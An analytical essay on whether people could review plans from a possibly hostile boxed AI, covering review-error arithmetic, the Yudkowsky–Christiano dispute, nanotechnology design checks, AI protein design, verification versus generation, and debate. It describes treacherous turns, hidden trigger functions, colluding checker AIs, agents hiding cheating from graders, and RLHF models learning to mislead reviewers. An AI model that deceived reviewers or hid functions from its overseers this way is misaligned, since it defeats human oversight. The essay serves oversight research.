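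A reviewer can sometimes work out the most harm an object could do without knowing its designer's intentions, but only if the object's effects stay roughly in proportion to its size. A matchbox-sized battery can't hold enough chemical energy to destroy a street, however cleverly someone designed it. The same reasoning doesn't work for a virus, which is tiny but copies itself, or for a message that persuades its readers to pass it on.

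A pivotal plan must stop developers in many countries, so the operators can't rule out disaster by showing that the plan is too weak to cause one. They have to show that its large effects fall only where they want them. For some plans, they could enforce this themselves. If the AI proposed repairs to hospital software, they could allow changes only to the named programs, then watch those programs in a test hospital. They would have much less control over machines that reproduce in the open air. Requiring the operators to understand everything about a plan is too strict, but even the weaker requirement to rule out disaster is hard to meet for the most powerful plans.

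### How much a review reduces the risk

Reviewers don't have to be perfect to be useful. Let *h* be the chance that a plan is hostile before anyone reads it, *d* the chance that the review rejects a hostile plan, and *f* the chance that it rejects a good one. The chance that an approved plan is hostile is then

$$\frac{h(1-d)}{h(1-d)+(1-h)(1-f)}.$$

If reviewers see 1,000 plans, half of them hostile, and reject a fifth of the good ones, they approve 400 good plans. If they catch 90 percent of the hostile plans, they also approve 50 hostile ones, which make up 11 percent of all approved plans. If they catch only 20 percent, they approve 400 hostile plans, so half of the approved plans are hostile, the same share as before the review.

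The table gives the chance that an approved plan is hostile for other values, with *f* fixed at 0.2:

| Chance that the plan is hostile before review | *d* = 0 | *d* = 0.2 | *d* = 0.9 | *d* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 1% | 0.13% | 0.013% |
| 50% | 56% | 50% | 11% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 92% | 90% | 53% | 10% |

When *d* is 0, an approved plan is slightly more likely to be hostile than it was before review. Approval has this effect whenever reviewers reject good plans more often than hostile ones. That could happen in practice, because an honest AI might leave in a step that puzzles people, while a hostile one would remove anything likely to worry them.

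Being stricter may not help much either if reviewers don't get better at telling hostile plans from good ones. Suppose half the plans are hostile, and the reviewers become so cautious that they reject 99 percent of the hostile plans and 90 percent of the good ones. The chance that an approved plan is hostile falls only from 11 to 9 percent.

Yudkowsky has said he would accept a bit less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. Assume for simplicity that every hostile plan would do this and no good plan would. If half of all plans are hostile, reviewers who catch 90 percent of the hostile ones easily meet his standard. If 99 percent of plans are hostile, reviewers have to catch more than 99 percent of the hostile ones. So his case against reviewing plans depends on two claims: that a powerful AI will probably be hostile, and that people will be bad at spotting hostile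 plans.

His pessimism about the alternative also makes an imperfect review more valuable. If everyone will almost certainly die unless somebody stops the other developers, a plan with an 11 percent chance of being hostile is much better than no plan. But operators who wrongly believed they were in this position would take a terrible risk unnecessarily.

Nobody knows what values to use in the formula. Researchers could estimate *d* for human opponents by asking experts to write disguised harmful plans and mixing them with honest ones. A more capable AI would presumably disguise its plans better than the experts, but nobody knows by how much. Testing reviewers on ordinary mistakes would be a poor substitute, because they could be good at catching those and still miss a flaw chosen to deceive them. The AI's past record can't establish *h* either, since a hostile AI might answer every question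 honestly until somebody asked for a plan that gave it a chance to do harm.

### Limits that hold for any agent

One objection is that people understand some domains well enough to identify limits on what any agent could do there. In a standard example from chemistry that Yampolskiy quotes, no agent, however clever, should be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive chemicals. He also quotes Michael Nielsen, who thought people could use the laws of physics to rule out some futures after a dominant AI arrived, even if their other predictions became less reliable.

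But firm limits usually depend on the domain being closed. Yudkowsky's *Logical game* distinguishes chess as a mathematical structure from chess in the real world, where a player can bribe the opponent, drug them or rearrange the pieces when they aren't looking. Even a tic-tac-toe program might in principle use its computer's transistors as a radio, get onto the internet and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch the other player. *Rich domain* calls a domain rich if it is too large and irregular for people to find all the best strategies, and if what they know of its workings doesn't let them easily set absolute limits on what can happen. It puts the human brain, the internet and the real world towards the rich end of a spectrum that starts with tic-tac-toe as pure mathematics.

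Another reply, which Yampolskiy quotes, is that people in the tenth century could not have set limits on what the twentieth century would do, and we have no reason to think ours is the first generation to know the true laws of the universe. This argument is stronger in some fields than in others. Physicists have tested the laws that govern ordinary matter with enormous precision, and medieval scholars had nothing comparable. If a modern chemist can't follow a design, it probably uses familiar laws in a combination too complicated to calculate. The chemist is then more like a chess novice than a medieval scholar shown an air conditioner. A novice who knows every rule may not see why a grandmaster gives up a queen, but can ask to see the moves that follow. The argument is much stronger in psychology, where people don't have a complete set of rules.

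### Will AI know so much that people don't?

Christiano says Yudkowsky is "wildly overconfident" that AI systems will be very alien and will understand many things that people do not. He thinks they may learn much of how to think by predicting what people write. They may also build up most of their scientific knowledge through explicit reasoning and experiments that human scientists could recognise, even if the systems' minds were very different. Above all, he expects AI to be fast and cheap, and these advantages could let it transform the world well before it had a superhuman understanding of most things.

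He also doubts that an AI able to carry out a pivotal act would necessarily be as good at manipulating people. Developers will train AI mainly for research and give it research tools, and many systems will work on it together. If so, AI might be superhuman at research before it is superhuman at persuasion. That would help reviewers, although hiding a flaw in a technical design may depend more on technical skill than on skill at persuasion.

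The best reply comes from Christiano's own list of difficulties. He writes that an AI may tamper with the sensors people rely on, using facts or ways of thinking so unfamiliar that people could not recognise the tampering even after examining the proposed action for a very long time. He also says that explicit scientific reasoning may be much less efficient than training a system to find models nobody can read. In that case, AI systems might inevitably understand things we don't, even if they were trying to help us do science.

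Christiano accepts that strong uncontainability could occur, but he disagrees with Yudkowsky about whether it will arrive before AI has done a great deal of useful work that people can follow. He also expects rapid progress, however, so the period in which people can follow an AI's work might be short. Rohin Shah is more hopeful about using that time. In his interview with Wiblin, he described overseeing superhuman systems as a problem that researchers can already work on and get better at by trial and error.

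### The comparison with sceptical theism

If we assume that a superintelligence could always have a strategy beyond our understanding, it is hard to see what evidence could count in its favour. Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* compares this reasoning with a position in the philosophy of religion. Some critics of belief in God point to suffering that seems to serve no greater good, such as a deer dying unseen in a forest fire, and infer that it probably serves none. Sceptical theists reply that people know too little to conclude this, since God may have reasons we can't grasp.

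Danaher finds a similar argument in *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom warns that an AI might behave well while people test it in a box and turn on them once it is strong enough, which he calls a "treacherous turn". In both cases, someone argues that we can't infer how things are from how they seem, because we are dealing with a mind far beyond ours. Danaher was writing about tests of an AI's behaviour, but his comparison also applies to plans, since Yudkowsky argues that a plan looking good to the operators proves very little.

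Critics of sceptical theism say that it leads to moral paralysis. Someone who finds a badly injured child tied to a tree would have no reason to help, because the suffering might serve a good that only God knows about. Danaher sees a parallel for AI. If a machine can hide its abilities, then Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing Watson might already be doing so while it waits for a chance to act. He considers two opposite conclusions. Either Bostrom's idea is absurd, like doubting that the sun will rise tomorrow, and Bostrom should drop or revise it, or Bostrom is right and people should shut down AI research altogether. Danaher doesn't choose between them, and says that legitimate concerns about AI survive his criticism.

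A defender of Yudkowsky can answer that a possibly hostile author gives us a specific reason for distrust, since anyone who wants people to carry out a harmful plan has a motive to make it look good. We can distrust a salesman on these grounds without doubting that the sun will rise. There is also some evidence of concealment by AI, since the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating from automatic graders. Danaher himself points out that the comparison between God and AI fails in a way that favours suspicion of AI, because a believer can treat all of creation as evidence about God, whereas operators see only how an AI behaves in an artificial setting.

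The review formula also shows that people need a good review only when there is a serious possibility that the system is hostile. If there is one chance in a million that a simple system is hostile, a useless review leaves the risk at about one in a million, and people can reasonably go ahead.

But Danaher's objection does count against anyone who assumes that a superintelligence would always think of a way round its reviewers. That assumption sets *d* to zero by definition, so no experiment could change it. To show that a review would fail, critics need to explain what the reviewers would miss and why they couldn't learn to see it. This is easiest for a plan that works by influencing the reviewers themselves, because people understand their own minds so poorly. For a machine or a medicine, the difficulty depends on how much of the design people can test before they have to trust it.

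## Could anyone check a nanotechnology design?

Yudkowsky's usual example of an answer that people could not judge is a design for a nanosystem, a set of machines built at the scale of molecules. Nobody has built one, and scientists disagree about whether anyone could. But a reviewer would face fairly definite questions about chemistry, simulation and testing, so we can ask at which stage a check would fail.

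### What Drexler proposed

Chemists usually mix molecules in a liquid or gas and let them collide at random until they react. Drexler proposed tiny mechanical arms that would hold reactive molecules and press them together at chosen points. He worked out the physics in his 1991 doctoral thesis and his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, which includes designs for molecular gears, bearings and computers.

Heat makes everything at this scale shake, so an arm can't hold its tip perfectly still. The typical distance by which the tip strays is

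$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{k_B T}{k_s}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and $k_s$ is the stiffness of the arm. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre strays by about 0.02 nanometres, an eighth of the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond. An arm a hundred times less stiff strays by 0.2 nanometres, which is enough to put a molecule in the wrong place. This is why Drexler and his followers favoured "diamondoid", meaning diamond or something similarly stiff.

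Arms that could build more arms would form a factory that could copy itself. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group of researchers who tried to develop Drexler's idea, describes a machine that might fit on a desk. It would take in simple molecules such as propane, and people would have to supply it with electricity and cooling. Yudkowsky usually imagines machines that move freely and get their materials and energy from their surroundings, so people couldn't stop them by cutting the power, as they could with the desktop factory.

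In Yudkowsky's argument, such machines could carry out a pivotal act, such as his example of melting all the GPUs. An AI with goals of its own could also use them to overpower humanity. In *AGI ruin*, on MIRI's website, he notes that an AI able to melt the GPUs would have both the skill and the permission to build nanotechnology. By asking for the pivotal act, the operators would therefore also be asking for the capability they most feared.

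### Are such machines possible?

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry. In 2001 he argued that an arm would need many "fingers" to control all the atoms around a reaction. He thought the fingers wouldn't fit, and that atoms would stick to them and not come off. In an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in 2003, Drexler answered that his machines needed no such fingers, since enzymes already bring molecules together in the right positions without gripping every atom. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water and can't make most of the materials that engineers use. The sceptical post *grey goo is unlikely* mentions that some of Drexler's supporters felt Smalley had invented an unworkable approach and then refuted it.

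A committee of the US National Research Council assessed the idea in 2006 and did not side fully with either man. It found that researchers could do the theoretical calculations but could not reliably predict the speed, error rates or range of reactions of a real system. It recommended funding people who could connect the theory to experiments.

*“Diamondoid bacteria” nanobots* (2023), by a computational physicist who uses the pen name titotal, describes an attempt by the Nanofactory Collaboration. The group simulated a tool meant to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. Lowering the pair onto the surface released energy, so that step looked easy. But when the tool pulled away, tearing the carbon off again took less energy than leaving it behind, much as Smalley would have expected. In one set of simulations, a tool with a germanium tip failed four times out of five, and a silicon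 version failed every time. In a later paper's more advanced simulation, the germanium tool always worked, which titotal considers unlikely.

The only experimental team in the project, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond and got a few poorly resolved images of its surface. Without clear images, nobody could have checked whether a carbon atom was in the right place. The team switched to silicon, where it operated a tiny mechanical switch. The Collaboration had hoped to mass-assemble complex structures by 2023, but it never placed even a few carbon atoms on diamond. titotal guesses that, at the current rate of research, factories of this kind are at least 60 years away, if they ever come.

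This record shows that a small, poorly funded group was nowhere near success, but not that the machines are impossible. Living cells are the best evidence that some molecular factories can exist, since a bacterium contains machinery that builds proteins to order and copies the whole cell. They are weaker evidence for machines that greatly outperform life. *grey goo is unlikely* points out, for instance, that a microscopic machine can't keep one part much hotter than another, as a 3D printer must when it melts its material, and that one made largely of a rare element would have difficulty collecting enough of it to copy itself.

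### Could an AI skip the experiments?

*Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance* argues that even if the machines are possible, inventing them would take years of laboratory work, however intelligent the inventor. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time because manufacturers have already studied every chip on it, but no comparable catalogue of parts exists for nanomachines. Physicists know the laws that govern the atoms but can't solve the equations exactly for anything large, so they use approximations and check them against measurements.

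Suppose a design has 100 new kinds of part, and each has a 95 percent chance of behaving as the AI predicts. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 do is 0.6 percent. One reader of the post replied that an AI could build in alternatives and wide safety margins. If each part had three different versions and only one had to work, the chance would rise to almost 99 percent. But that calculation also assumes independent errors, and a mistake in the AI's simulation method could make all three versions fail at once.

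Yudkowsky replied to the post that in 2008, people told him even a superintelligence probably couldn't work out how proteins fold. AlphaFold 2, which was nowhere near a superintelligence, later predicted the shapes of natural proteins. An AI designing proteins would have an easier task, because it could choose ones that fold in especially predictable ways. This history is a good reason to distrust claims that a problem is too complicated for AI. It is weaker evidence that an AI could do without experiments, since AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

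Drexler makes a related point in his later book *Radical Abundance*. Engineers built bridges long before they could calculate the stresses in them, and today they look up the strength of a grade of steel in a table rather than calculate it from physical laws. A designer can therefore succeed with incomplete knowledge, but someone first had to measure the steel's strength by pulling samples apart.

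The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo told titotal that the history of human research missed the main question, which was whether a million superintelligences could do the job in a few years. The two exchanged guesses and were frank about how rough they were:

| Claim | Kokotajlo | titotal |
|---|---|---|
| A self-copying diamondoid factory is possible | About 80% | 0 to 10% |
| A self-copying machine better than existing life is possible in some material | 95% | Above 95% |
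| A million cooperating superintelligences could build something like it within a few years | About 50% | Probably not |

Kokotajlo's standard for "better than existing life" was more demanding than titotal's, but they largely agreed that some such machine could exist. They disagreed about how quickly anyone could develop it. Kokotajlo thought people could act as the AIs' hands, and that a specialised automated laboratory might take less than a year or two to build. But titotal expected experiments to be the bottleneck for an AI working in secret, because human staff work at human speed and would also have to build any laboratory that replaced them.

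For the operators of a boxed AI, this disagreement is partly about how much they would learn before they had to decide. If the design needs years of experiments, people will carry them out, see which parts fail and have many chances to stop. *Making Nanobots* adds that the experiments would be so specific to nanotechnology that an AI could hardly disguise them as something else. If the AI can do without experiments, it may hand over a finished design that the operators have no relevant experience to help them judge.

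### Taking a design through review

Suppose a boxed AI submits a finished design for free-moving machines that disable AI chips. The operators have good chemists, plenty of money and no reason to hurry.

They could start with the chemistry of single parts. For a small group of atoms, chemists can estimate whether a structure is stable and how much energy a reaction needs. They can also catch some bad interactions. For example, the Collaboration's own calculations showed that two of its carbon-carrying tools would fuse if their tips met. A part that fails such a check may need redesigning, but a part that passes may still not work. The germanium tool failed in most runs of one simulation and succeeded in every run of another, and only an experiment could show which was right.

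Simulating a whole machine is harder. A cube of diamond a ten-thousandth of a millimetre wide contains about 176 million atoms, far too many for the methods chemists trust most. Reviewers would have to treat groups of atoms as single components with known properties, as chip designers do when they simulate a circuit without tracking each electron. Using their own software, they could check whether the gears mesh and the motors have enough power. The simulation would not show any effect the software leaves out, such as an unforeseen reaction between two components.

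Laboratory tests of components give the strongest evidence, because a measurement doesn't depend on the AI's honesty or on anyone's theory. If an arm is supposed to place a molecule correctly 999,999 times in a million, the operators can count its mistakes. But the result applies only to that arm on its own, under the conditions and for the length of time they tested. Existing laboratories may also be unable to make the parts. To get parts to test, the operators would then have to build and run a version of the AI's factory, which is one of the machines they had meant to review.

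The complete machine also has to work outside the laboratory. Reviewers could watch the machines in a sealed chamber with a good selection of computers, but not with every hospital monitor and car on Earth. Tests could also miss rare faults. If reviewers watched a billion machines and saw no dangerous fault, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about three machines in a billion have one. But a single machine that doubled 60 times would have more than a billion billion descendants, so over three billion of them could still be faulty.

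Operators could reduce this risk by insisting on machines that need something absent from nature, such as an artificial ingredient or a constant radio signal. They could test this by withholding the ingredient or switching off the signal and seeing whether the machines stop. But the machines might have another source that nobody had found.

The remaining problem is hidden functions. Reviewers can require a purpose for every component, reject anything unexplained and check that the finished object matches the plans. This work is manageable if the design repeats a few simple modules millions of times, so reviewers could refuse irregular designs even if those performed better. But they can't easily rule out a component that has a secret purpose as well as a legitimate one. In 2016 Kaiyuan Yang and colleagues at the University of Michigan showed how small a hidden function can be by making a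 computer processor with a tiny added circuit that stayed inactive in ordinary tests. A particular, very unlikely pattern of activity would charge the circuit, which would then give an attacker control. Engineers fully understood how the circuit worked, but it was hard to find among all the others.

### Proteins that work before anyone can explain them

Biologists already use AI designs that they don't fully understand, and they judge the designs by making and testing them. A common task is to design a binder, a small protein that attaches to a chosen target protein. A laboratory can produce the binder, mix it with the target and measure how firmly the two hold together without knowing why the AI chose a particular amino acid sequence.

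In August 2026 Anthropic published results for two of its models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026), the models succeeded with 14 of 15 targets. That figure counts targets, so it doesn't show what share of individual designs worked. Adaptyv Bio, a company that wrote up the benchmark, describes the aim as a loop in which an AI designs thousands of molecules, an automated laboratory measures them and the AI learns from the results, so a failed design does little harm and can even be useful.

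Larger designs fail more often. In 2025 researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 302 candidates they made, 16 worked, or about 5 percent, according to Particle.news' *AI Designs Functional Bacteriophage Genomes That Kill E. Coli*. Asimov Press' *AI-Designed Phages* says that people could not have designed these genomes by reasoning, and that some of the viruses differ enough from all known ones to count as new species. So researchers can recognise a working design in the laboratory even when no person could have produced it.

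Someone who tests 55 designs with a 5 percent hit rate has about a 95 percent chance of finding one that works. Nobody could use this method for a pivotal act, because a failure in the first full trial might leave no chance to try again. Testing also gets harder as designs get larger. CAS, the division of the American Chemical Society that indexes chemical research, reports that the main obstacle to medical use is now making and screening the viruses, because as genomes get longer, the number of designs people have to build rises much faster than the computation needed to generate them. A nanosystem would be larger and much less familiar, and the AI would have no equivalent of the roughly two million natural virus genomes that the researchers used for training.

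### The disputed enzyme discovery

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 AI agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, a type of enzyme, and picked 20 to examine more closely. One agent noticed a string of short, repeating pieces of DNA beside one of these genes. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Human scientists then did the laboratory experiments.

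Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had studied the same system for four years. He had shared drafts of his unpublished work with Claude. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), the bioengineer Seth Shipman confirms that many specialists already knew about these systems. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system and that Claude had not trained on users' conversations. Mestre accepts that he can't prove his work was used. He told CNN, in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, that he thought it more likely that people had played a larger part in guiding the search than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*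 adds that Anthropic acknowledged earlier research on the enzyme and claimed only to have recognised the pattern beside it.

Biologists can settle some of this without trusting anyone, by looking up the DNA, checking whether the repeats are there and testing what the system does. Nobody knows yet what it does, and the gene-editing use that Anthropic hopes for is only a possibility. The search took less than a day, but the experiments that could explain what it found will take much longer. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge.

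Laboratory tests can't show how the AI arrived at its result. That affects who deserves credit for an enzyme, but with a nanosystem, the operators would badly want to know why the AI had chosen one design over many others that would also have worked. The enzyme dispute suggests that outsiders can find such a question hard to answer, even with a published report and a specialist who has studied the same system for years. Anthropic's own records might contain the answer, and the operators of a boxed AI would at least have their own records to check.

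### What the tests miss if the designer is hostile

A binder test measures whether a protein attaches to its target, but not what else the protein does, so drug developers run many more tests before giving a new medicine to patients. Those tests concentrate on harms that earlier drugs have caused. That is sensible protection against accidents, but a hostile AI might know the standard tests as well as the testers do.

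The AI could design a machine that behaves perfectly until certain conditions occur together. If the trigger is one particular setting of 40 yes-or-no conditions, there are about 1.1 trillion combinations, and testing them all at a million a day would take around 3,000 years. Looking for the mechanism that detects the trigger would work better, because it takes up space and must connect to something. But it might be as inconspicuous as the circuit in the Michigan chip.

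Operators could ask another AI to check the design. Yudkowsky doubts this would help if the checker is also hostile and both systems are far more capable than people. In *AGI ruin*, he imagines one AI that secretly wants to make staples and another, checking its nanosystem, that secretly wants to make paperclips. The designer could commit to sharing the universe with any checker that let the design through. This requires two AIs that can verify each other's commitments without talking, and no current system is known to be able to do that. The scenario is a reason to choose the checker carefully, but it gives little reason to expect today's systems to collude this way.

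A more promising precaution is to use the AI's idea and throw away its design. If the operators learn from the design that a certain reaction places carbon reliably, they can confirm this in the laboratory and then build their own design around the reaction. Any secret function that depended on the exact arrangement of parts in the AI's design would probably be lost. The human version would take longer to develop and perform worse, and the AI could still suggest an idea that is dangerous in every version. The precaution also fails if people can copy the design but can't understand the principle behind it, as in strong cognitive uncontainability.

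### If the technology proves impossible

Yudkowsky offers nanotechnology as a concrete example and a lower limit on what a very capable AI could do, so his argument doesn't strictly need it. But nanotechnology has had more detailed engineering work behind it than most imagined technologies, so if it turned out to be impossible, we should be somewhat less confident that a superintelligence would quickly find another technology as decisive. Yudkowsky has also misjudged nanotechnology before. According to titotal, he guessed in 1999 that it would arrive no later than 2010.

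If nanotechnology is impossible, an AI takeover would probably be slower, but the danger would remain. *Making Nanobots* accepts that an AI could harm or control people in other ways, for example by turning them against one another. But most ways of killing everyone would also leave the AI with nobody to make its chips or run its power stations. Until it could replace those workers, the AI would have a reason to cooperate with people, who could use the time to study and correct it. Better robots and automated factories would shorten that period.

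Losing nanotechnology would mainly make a boxed AI less useful. Without machines that could melt the GPUs, its operators would have even fewer ways to stop other developers by force. They would have to rely on work such as software repairs, monitoring, political agreements and alignment research. Yudkowsky's claim that every valuable answer is uncheckable would lose its clearest example, and people can check much of the work on software and monitoring piece by piece. Alignment research would still be hard to check, because a new AI, like a hostile nanomachine, might behave well only in the laboratory.

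## Is checking a plan easier than making one?

A boxed AI that did good alignment research would be very valuable if people could tell good research from bad. Christiano thinks they often could, because checking work usually takes much less effort than producing it. Yudkowsky thinks no plan can be both pivotal and checkable. They disagree partly about what the operators would have to check. People can often confirm a flaw once someone points it out, but confirming that a plan has no flaws is much harder.

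### The case from ordinary research

Christiano writes in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that Yudkowsky's claim doesn't match practical experience in research and development, where "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He gave three examples in an online exchange with John Wentworth: reviewing a paper takes less time than writing one, investigators often catch a fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it, and people can tell that a program is useful to them even if they couldn't have written it.

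These examples show that checking is easier than producing, but the operators also need checking to be easy enough to finish. If an AI produced a design that would have taken people a thousand years, checking it could take a tenth as long and still require a century. Christiano predicts that AI systems will build large projects out of small tasks with quick feedback. If he is right, reviewers could test many of the pieces as they went along.

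But testing every piece doesn't guarantee that the whole is safe. Yudkowsky made a similar point in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, about a plan to build a very capable system out of many modest AIs that each work for a single day. He called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese produces sensible Chinese answers by following written rules. If none of the small AIs understands what the whole system is doing, their good intentions can't steer it. Christiano agreed that well-meaning parts can add up to a system with bad aims. He thought the danger came from particular kinds of optimisation that designers might avoid, and he wanted experiments to find out how much intellectual work people can divide this way.

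### Problems with a quick test

*Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), a blog post, gives a clear example where checking is easier. Suppose someone multiplies two 1,000-digit prime numbers and asks you to recover them from the product. Finding them is practically impossible, but anyone with a computer can check a proposed answer in a split second by multiplying the numbers.

Computer scientists put yes-or-no questions of this kind in a class called NP. A question *x* belongs to the class if every "yes" has a short piece of evidence *w* that a fast program *V* can check:

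$$\text{the answer to } x \text{ is yes} \iff \text{there is a short } w \text{ with } V(x,w)=1.$$

NP is the class of questions for which a "yes" answer has evidence that a program can check quickly. If the question is whether a number has a factor below a million, the evidence is the factor. Most computer scientists believe that for some questions in NP, no fast program can find the answer. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato study a similar difference in software, between discovering true statements about what a program does and checking statements that someone else supplies.

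Wentworth objected that computer scientists define NP to include only problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, so the theory can't show that checking is easy in general. His counterexample was the task of writing a program that eventually stops. Anyone can write one, but the halting problem shows that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop.

Christiano replied that a customer doesn't have to accept every program. If someone asks for a pile of sand at least six inches tall and receives one that is 6.000001 inches, they can ask for a taller pile instead of buying a better ruler. In the same way, the customer can send back a program that doesn't obviously stop. Wentworth answered that this may not work against an adversary, who would look for a program that seemed obviously fine to the customer but wasn't.

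Plans for a pivotal act don't come with a program like *V*. *LLM verification* (2025) contrasts checking whether code passes a specific test, which is cheap, with checking whether it does everything its specification requires, which is costly. It also counts the soundness of a human-written proof and the quality of an academic paper as costly to check. The safety of a plan is harder still, because it is a claim about every situation that might arise:

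$$\text{plan } p \text{ is safe} \iff \text{for every situation } s,\ p \text{ causes no catastrophe in } s.$$

Someone can show that the plan is unsafe by describing to the operators one situation in which it goes badly, but no single example can show that it is safe. Christiano makes a similar distinction about software. He accepts that it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security problem, but says that verifying a correct claim about a particular problem is quite easy in practice. He therefore wants AI systems to search for problems and people to judge what they find.

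### Buying things you can't judge

Wentworth thinks Christiano is badly wrong about how well delegation works. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he writes that if he thoroughly researched a random thing he had bought for his house, he would usually expect to find that it was bad in ways he had missed and would have paid to avoid. Buyers don't notice these defects, so companies have little reason to fix them. He expects people who delegate alignment research to AI to have the same problem, because they don't fully understand what they want or know what to look for.

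One of his examples is choosing the fridge that best serves his long-term values. He couldn't write a test for this. He also couldn't check an AI's mathematical proof that one fridge was the best, because he wouldn't know whether its assumptions about his values were right. Another example is a company where 100 workers each make one part of a product that fails if any part is bad. The company can't afford repeated tests of the whole product. If it fails, a worker may still not know whether their part was good. This is a problem for large projects built from small tasks if people can run the finished project only once.

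Critics replied that Wentworth had changed the question. They argued that a fridge's owner may never notice some of its flaws, but would find it far harder to build a better one. This is a good defence of Christiano's claim as he stated it, but it doesn't show that owners can detect every important defect.

Wentworth's examples are mostly about whether a product is as good as it could be, whereas the operators mainly need to know that a plan won't cause a disaster. An electrician can check that a fridge won't start a fire without knowing whether it is the best one for its owner. But the operators have nothing like the electrician's long experience with fires. Wentworth still thinks there is a significant chance that people will successfully hand most alignment work to AI, though he doesn't expect such delegation to usually work.

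It can also take a long time to learn how to check something. In a related online discussion, one participant cited AES, a cipher that protects much of the world's data. The participant guessed that designing AES took perhaps a tenth of the effort researchers had already spent learning what makes a cipher good, including by discovering attacks. Nobody has yet proved AES secure. Christiano still thought recognising a good cipher was clearly easier than inventing one. Both can be right, because checking can be easy for experts in an established field and very hard for people who are still creating their field. Alignment researchers are closer to the second group.

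### A proposer who wants to mislead

The manufacturers in Wentworth's examples don't care about defects that buyers miss, but a hostile AI would deliberately look for them. Yudkowsky's *Challenges* gives the example of a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Developers can easily check that it solves the cube by running it, but it might also change the computer's memory in a pattern that sends out mobile-phone signals. To rule this out, they would have to show that the program was designed only to solve the cube. Yudkowsky calls this the "X-and-only-X" problem, where X is the property that people can easily test.

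Christiano replied in comments on the same essay that he would have a smarter AI check the weaker one's actions and give the checker access to the weaker AI's internal workings. He would also look for situations in which the weaker AI was especially likely to do harm, or for proofs that it wouldn't. He thought both tasks were hard but saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic about them. His answer assumes that the checker is trustworthy. He hoped to get a trustworthy checker by starting with weak systems and improving them in steps.

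Some critics of delegation argue that convincing bad proposals far outnumber good ones. Suppose that 2<sup>200</sup> possible proposals would look good to a reviewer and that 2<sup>100</sup> of those are good. An AI picking at random among them would have a one in 2<sup>100</sup> chance of choosing a good one, which is practically zero. Christiano objected that the same argument would apply to people, yet human researchers do sometimes produce good work. They aren't picking at random, because they are trying to solve the problem. We therefore can't infer from the count how often an AI's proposals would be bad. But rewarding an AI only for looking good could still go wrong, because the reward doesn't favour the good proposals over the much larger number of convincing bad ones.

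Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested a mild version of this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained AI models with a common method that rewards answers people are likely to approve of, then gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to judge the models' answers. After the training, people approved wrong answers more often, by 24.1 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18.3 points on programming tasks. The models had not become better at the tasks, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone. Reviewers with more time would probably have done better, but the experiment supports Yudkowsky's point that an AI trained to win approval can learn to exploit its reviewers' mistakes.

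Christiano and Wentworth also disagreed about whether some flaws are hard to recognise even after someone points them out. Christiano had looked at entries in a contest for malicious code that appears innocent, and found the tricks fairly easy to see once someone had explained them. Wentworth said that we wouldn't expect to notice the really difficult examples, so not having seen any is weak evidence that none exist. Christiano suggested software as a fair test. If an expert claims to have found a security flaw and he can't follow her reasoning, she can prove it by breaking into the system. She can do this on a copy without hurting anyone, but people can't always demonstrate a flaw in a plan for the whole world so safely.

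### Critics and debate

Scalable oversight is well suited to finding the flaws in a plan. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike imagines an AI that writes an entire code base. People would struggle to find all the subtle bugs, but if a second AI pointed out a possible bug, they could much more easily judge whether it was real. However, the second AI may miss a bug or choose not to mention it, so if it reports nothing, the operators still don't know whether the code is safe.

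Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way of giving an AI a reason to speak up in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It works as follows:

1. The operators ask two AIs a question, such as whether a hospital should install a certain software repair.
2. Each AI gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements that defend their own answer or attack the other's.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which AI gave the more truthful and useful information.
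5. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser by the same amount.

If the repair secretly copies patient records to an outside computer, the AI that opposes it can win by pointing to the line of code that does this. The judge then only has to understand that line. Irving and his co-authors hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, so both AIs would do best by telling the truth.

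They also showed that debate could in theory handle problems far beyond NP. Suppose the question is whether White can force a win from some position in a complicated board game. A written strategy would have to cover every possible reply by Black and might be too long for anyone to read. But two perfect players can settle the question by playing a single game, and the judge only has to see who won. In the same way, debate lets a judge with limited time settle any question in PSPACE, a class that contains all of NP and probably much more. The result assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge makes no mistakes about the final point.

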